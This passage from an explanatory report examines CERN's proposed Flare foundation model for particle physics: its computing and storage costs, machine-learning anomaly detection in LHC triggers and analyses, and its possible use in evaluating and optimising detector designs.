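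The specialised algorithms in Wuchterl's proposal would have been similar, and small enough for physicists to tune on a local cluster. But the proposal gave no measurements, and it is unclear how much accuracy would be lost in going from a large collision model to a small network. A small network could also learn directly from the simulation's labels, so training it on the large model's outputs would help only if they added something the labels lack.

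If distillation worked, it could reduce Flare's computing needs enough to make it practical for stored events. A network as fast as MLPF would need about 200 GPUs to process 10,000 events a second. The trigger would remain difficult, since 750,000 events a second would take 15,000 GPUs. Networks there would have to be even smaller, or run only on events that had passed faster tests.

#### Computing one representation and reusing it

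The shared event representation that Pierini described to Duncombe could also save computing. An experiment would run Flare once on each event and store the result. Every analysis would then train a small network on the stored numbers. Hallin expects foundation models in general to save resources in this way once they are pretrained.

This would avoid running Flare again for every analysis, but the first pass would still take 3.5 million GPU-days for each year of ATLAS data. Reprocessing that data with a new version would take another 3.5 million.

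Storage could also be a problem. Mokhtar and colleagues kept 128 numbers for each particle in their test of MLPF. At two bytes per number, an event with 5,000 particles would take 1.3 megabytes, whereas ATLAS wants most analyses at the HL-LHC to use a format of only 10 kilobytes per event. A year of recorded events would fill about 90 petabytes. In 2020, the ATLAS Collaboration estimated that it could afford 510 to 930 petabytes of disk in 2028 and would need more than 1,000 even in its most optimistic scenario. Storing a single list of 1,024 numbers per event would take only about 0.14 petabytes a year, but it would lose much of the detail about individual particles.

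#### Using it on selected events

Physicists could also run Flare only where better accuracy matters most. In a search for pairs of Higgs bosons, for example, they might first select 100 million promising events. Processing these with a GPT-3-sized model would take about 5,000 GPU-days, or just over a day on 4,000 GPUs. But physicists would have to select the events with existing software, so Flare would add to the reconstruction chain rather than replace it, and it could not recover events that this software had wrongly rejected.

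## Could it flag unexpected signals and assess detector designs?

CERN also wants Flare to flag unexpected signals and evaluate future detector designs, but has not said how it would do either. Physicists already have working tools for finding unexpected signals, some of which run in the trigger. Automated detector design is at a much earlier stage.

### How anomaly detection works

Most LHC searches target one hypothetical particle, so they can miss particles that nobody has thought of. Anomaly detection selects unusual events without specifying what kind of particle caused them.

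One way to do this is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each event into a few numbers and then tries to restore the original. Physicists train it on ordinary collisions, so it should restore those well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the total squared error:

s = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where x_i is a measured property of the event and x′_i is the restored value. Suppose an event has two jets of 100 and 90 GeV, and the network restores them as 98 and 91. The score is 4 + 1 = 5. If another event has four muons of 50 GeV each, which is rare, the network might restore them as 45, 40, 10 and 5 GeV, giving a score of 3,750.

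Another way is to compare events in one mass range with events in neighbouring ranges. A new particle that decays to two jets would add events in which the jets' combined mass is close to the particle's mass. Physicists choose a mass window and train a classifier to separate the events in it from background events, which they take from the neighbouring ranges or generate with a network trained on those ranges. The two samples should look alike unless the window contains a new particle, in which case the classifier can learn what distinguishes the extra events, even though nobody has labelled them.

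The classifier's output z estimates p_data/(p_data + p_background). If a fraction μ of the events in the window are signal, the likelihood ratio is

p_signal/p_background = [z/(1 − z) − (1 − μ)]/μ

Hsu and colleagues used this formula in EveNet's search for the upsilon. With μ = 1%, an event with z = 0.5 has a ratio of 1, so it is equally typical of signal and background. At z = 0.6 the ratio is 51. Physicists then select events with high ratios, or give them more weight, and check whether their masses form a peak.

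In a worked example on simulated collisions, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports that a simple classifier of this kind can improve a signal's significance by a factor of 1.95, which would turn an excess of 2.6 standard deviations into one of about five. But the method needs enough signal events to train the classifier. An autoencoder can score a single event, which makes it suitable for the trigger.

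### Anomaly detection in the trigger

CMS runs two anomaly-detection networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, in the fast electronics of its trigger. ATLAS has a similar system called GELATO. Pearkes (2025) gives the dates they started taking data, and *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2023) lists AXOL1TL's inputs.

| | AXOL1TL (CMS) | CICADA (CMS) | GELATO, first stage (ATLAS) |
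|---|---|---|---|
| Started taking data | May 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025 |
| Input | 10 jets, 4 muons, 4 electrons or photons, missing momentum | Energies from 4,032 calorimeter towers | 6 jets, 4 taus, 4 muons, missing momentum |
| Decision time | 50–80 nanoseconds | 50–80 nanoseconds | 25 nanoseconds |

These networks have to be very small. In 2023 tests, AXOL1TL used less than 1% of its chip's resources. The version CMS ran in 2024 kept only the half of the autoencoder that compresses the event, and calculated the score from the compressed numbers. For CICADA, CMS trained a larger autoencoder and then a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's scores, which is a form of distillation. In 2025, CMS changed AXOL1TL's score to the squared error. Giacalone reports that at the same trigger rate, the new version finds more events than the old one for most of the simulated signals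 CMS tried.

The CMS networks selected more than four billion events in 2024, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). Almost 740 million of these would otherwise have been lost because no other first-stage trigger algorithm selected them. The muon pairs in AXOL1TL's events show clear peaks at the masses of known particles such as the Z boson, although CMS never gave the network those masses. CMS has not yet found a new particle in these events and says it needs further analysis to draw physics conclusions. It also acknowledges that both networks favour events with many particles or high energies, which ordinary triggers usually keep.

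GELATO has a second stage, an autoencoder in the processor farm. Sugizaki (2025), in *GELATO*, gives a target of 500 extra events a second for the first stage and 10 for the second. In simulation, with 1,000 extra events a second allowed, the first stage selected 5–70% of events from various signals. The second stage kept 3–30% of those. ATLAS ran GELATO at reduced rates in 2025 and at its target rates in 2026. Addepalli (2026), in *R&D Monte Carlo Sample Request towards a GELATO Analysis*, shows that ATLAS was still planning in June how to analyse the data.

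A model as large as GPT-3 would take seconds per event, so Flare could not do this job itself. It could search events the trigger already kept, or serve as the teacher for a small trigger network, as the larger autoencoder did for CICADA.

### What pretrained models have added

Physicists used to get better results by giving an anomaly detector a few well-chosen quantities than by giving it every particle. *Full Phase Space Resonant Anomaly Detection* (2023) found that using all the particles helped only when the hidden signal already had a significance of about 5–6 standard deviations, at which point physicists would hardly need an anomaly detector.

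Pretraining has made much weaker signals detectable. Mikuni tested OmniLearn on simulated pairs of jets, each pair described by 1,674 numbers. Earlier methods that used all this information could detect a signal only if it was more than 3% of the background, or about four standard deviations. OmniLearn detected a signal that was 0.7% of the background, or about two standard deviations.

Pretraining also helped with recorded collisions. Bhimji and colleagues treated top quarks, which make up only about 0.1% of the CMS jets they used, as if they were unknown. Networks trained from scratch barely detected them or missed them, while OmniLearned passed the discovery threshold of five standard deviations. In a second test, they used OmniLearned without fine-tuning and took its existing output for generic jets with three prongs (dense cores) as the anomaly score. This also worked, but larger versions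 did slightly worse. Bhimji and colleagues suspect the larger versions had learned more of the simulation's flaws.

EveNet's search for the upsilon also depended on pretraining, but other methods can find the particle without it. An earlier search, described in *Isolating Unisolated Upsilons with Anomaly Detection in CMS Open Data* (2025), used quantities chosen by physicists and raised the significance of an excess from 1.6 standard deviations to well over five. Pretrained models may be most useful when physicists don't know which quantities to choose.

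### Different models flag different events

*Searching for Anomalies with Foundation Models* (Mikuni and Nachman, 2026) compared the smallest and largest versions of OmniLearned on the same CMS data, using the same anomaly score to select the roughly 1,000 most unusual events with each. Known processes explained the small model's selection well, but the large model's selection contained an unexpected excess of jets with masses around 130 GeV.

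The excess had a significance of 3.3 standard deviations. This rose to 4.25 when Mikuni and Nachman also required the second jet to be heavier than 90 GeV and at least one jet to have a b tag. It fell to 3.47 when they allowed more freedom in the top-quark background, and to 0.99 when they selected events with a CMS tagger for particles that decay to b quarks. The tagger picked only 20–40% of the events the large model picked.

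Pairs of Higgs bosons would look similar, but to explain the excess, the LHC would have to produce them about 4,000 times as often as predicted, which earlier searches rule out. Mikuni and Nachman do not claim a discovery, and they say their series of selections makes the significance harder to interpret. They used less than half of the data CMS recorded in 2016, so CMS could check the excess with a much larger sample.

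The choice of representation also matters for whole events. Genovese, Ploner and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC*, trained networks to represent 12 known processes and used autoencoders to search those representations for Higgs pairs, which they had left out of the training. When set to accept 10% of ordinary jet events, the autoencoders found 65% to 97% of the Higgs pairs, depending on the network and the size of its representation. An autoencoder that used the original measurements found 77%, so a learned representation can make a signal easier or harder to find.

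Training with simulation labels generally gave better results than self-supervision, which is encouraging for Flare. But Higgs pairs that decay to b quarks leave familiar objects in the detector, and reconstruction might lose the evidence of a less familiar signal. For example, a heavy, slow, charged particle could cross the whole detector and leave a track much like a muon's. If Flare's training included only known particle types, the model might list it as a muon, and a search that used only the particle list could miss it. Flare's developers could reduce this risk by also searching the model's internal representation or the original detector signals, and by including hypothetical particles in the pretraining.

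Detector faults also produce unusual data. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection System for Data Quality Monitoring in the CMS ECAL* describes how CMS uses autoencoders to find faults in its electromagnetic calorimeter. Physicists therefore can't tell from a high anomaly score alone whether they have found a new particle or a broken module. Changes in pile-up or in the detector's response can also shift the scores, so CMS has to monitor its trigger networks and retrain them periodically.

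Genovese and colleagues propose investigating flagged events by dividing the representation into regions, comparing the flagged events with known ones in the same region, and ranking physical quantities by how much they differ. For Higgs pairs, the number of b-tagged jets ranked first. Physicists could also compare the time and the position in the detector, because a fault would probably be concentrated in one period or one group of sensors.

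### Tests with hidden signals

Physicists can test these methods by hiding a simulated signal in a sample. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021) describes a community challenge of this kind. In one sample, an autoencoder found an excess at 3.9 TeV, close to the hidden particle's mass of 3.8 TeV. The excess was 2.1 standard deviations, which is far too weak for a discovery. In a sample with no signal, the largest excess it found was 0.8 standard deviations.

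CMS ran similar tests in a search for heavy particles that decay to two unusual jets. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, reports that all five anomaly-detection methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the jets' internal structure, but less sensitive than one designed for the hidden signal. Designing a search for the wrong signal can be worse than not specialising at all, because selecting jets with two prongs made a signal with three prongs harder to find.

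The gain was largest for jets containing six quarks each, where the methods cut the signal needed for a discovery by a factor of 6.4. When CMS applied them to its data from 2016 to 2018, the largest excess was 2.9 standard deviations, which is not significant, especially in a search that covers many masses.

CMS also tested whether it could identify a particle after finding it. It used one of the methods to isolate top quarks in recorded data without labels, then looked at which quantities had most influenced the score. These pointed to a particle with a mass of about 173 GeV that produces a b quark and three prongs, which correctly describes the top quark.

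Flare's developers could run the same kinds of test, and leave some known processes out of the pretraining and use them as hidden signals. They would also need samples without a signal to measure how often the model raises false alarms. Even if the model passed many of these tests, they would cover only signals that somebody had thought to simulate.

### Comparing detector designs

To compare possible detectors, physicists repeat four steps:

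1. They choose a layout, such as the number of calorimeter layers and the size of the cells.
2. They simulate collisions in it.
3. They reconstruct the particles from the simulated signals.
4. They measure the performance, for example the jet-energy resolution, and change the layout.

Physicists have to retune conventional particle-flow software for each detector layout, which slows down assessing detector designs. Without retuning, a comparison can favour the wrong design. Suppose one calorimeter measures jets to 5%, and another with smaller cells could measure them to 4%. If software tuned for the larger cells splits showers incorrectly in the smaller ones, the better calorimeter might reach only 6% and appear worse.

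A pretrained model could adapt to each detector layout with less simulation. When Mokhtar and colleagues moved MLPF to a second detector, pretraining saved about 900,000 simulated events. At that rate, it would take about 25 layouts to save as many events as the 22 million used for pretraining. If CERN had already trained Flare for other purposes, the saving would begin with the first layout.

The comparison might still be unfair, because the model would probably adapt best to layouts similar to those in its pretraining. An unconventional detector could then seem worse than it is. For the most promising layouts, designers could check this by fine-tuning the model on far more events or by training a separate network from scratch for each layout.

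### Automated optimisation

Researchers have begun to automate the choice of the next layout as well. They train a surrogate, a small network that predicts performance directly from the design. If S(θ) is the predicted error for a design with parameters θ, they can improve the design with

θ_new = θ − η ∇S(θ)

where ∇S(θ) shows how the error changes with each parameter and η sets the size of the step. If thickening a layer by 1 mm is predicted to reduce the error, the next design has a thicker layer. The researchers then simulate designs near the new one, update the surrogate and repeat.

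*End-to-End Detector Optimization with Diffusion models* (2025) applies such a loop to a sampling calorimeter, which alternates layers of dense material with layers of sensors. The program can adjust both continuous properties, such as thickness, and discrete ones, such as the material of a layer.

It may also be possible to compare designs without tuning a reconstruction algorithm for each. *End-to-End Optimal Detector Design with Mutual Information Surrogates* (2025) proposes judging a design by how much its signals reveal about the particles. For a particle's energy E and the detector's signals X, the mutual information is

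I(E; X) = H(E) − H(E | X)

where H(E) is the uncertainty about the energy before the measurement and H(E | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) uses this measure to optimise the layer thicknesses of a simplified calorimeter, with a penalty if the total exceeds 35 cm. If the approach works for whole detectors, designers would have less need for Flare in the early stages. They would still have to show that real software could extract the information.

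*Differentiable Surrogate for Detector Simulation and Design with Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces the calorimeter simulation with a network that lets designers calculate how design changes would alter the signals, but it does not optimise a detector. All this work on calorimeters is still far from designing a complete experiment, where a thicker calorimeter may require a larger and more expensive magnet.

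Pierini told Swissinfo in *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries* that he expects scientists will eventually "ask AI to fully design detectors". CERN's plan for Flare mentions only evaluating designs. Flare would come too late for the ATLAS and CMS upgrades, which are already under construction, but it could help with detectors for the Future Circular Collider, which CERN hopes to build as the LHC's successor in the 2040s. The new collider would first collide electrons with positrons, so a model pretrained on proton collisions would have to adapt to a new kind of collision as well as a new detector.
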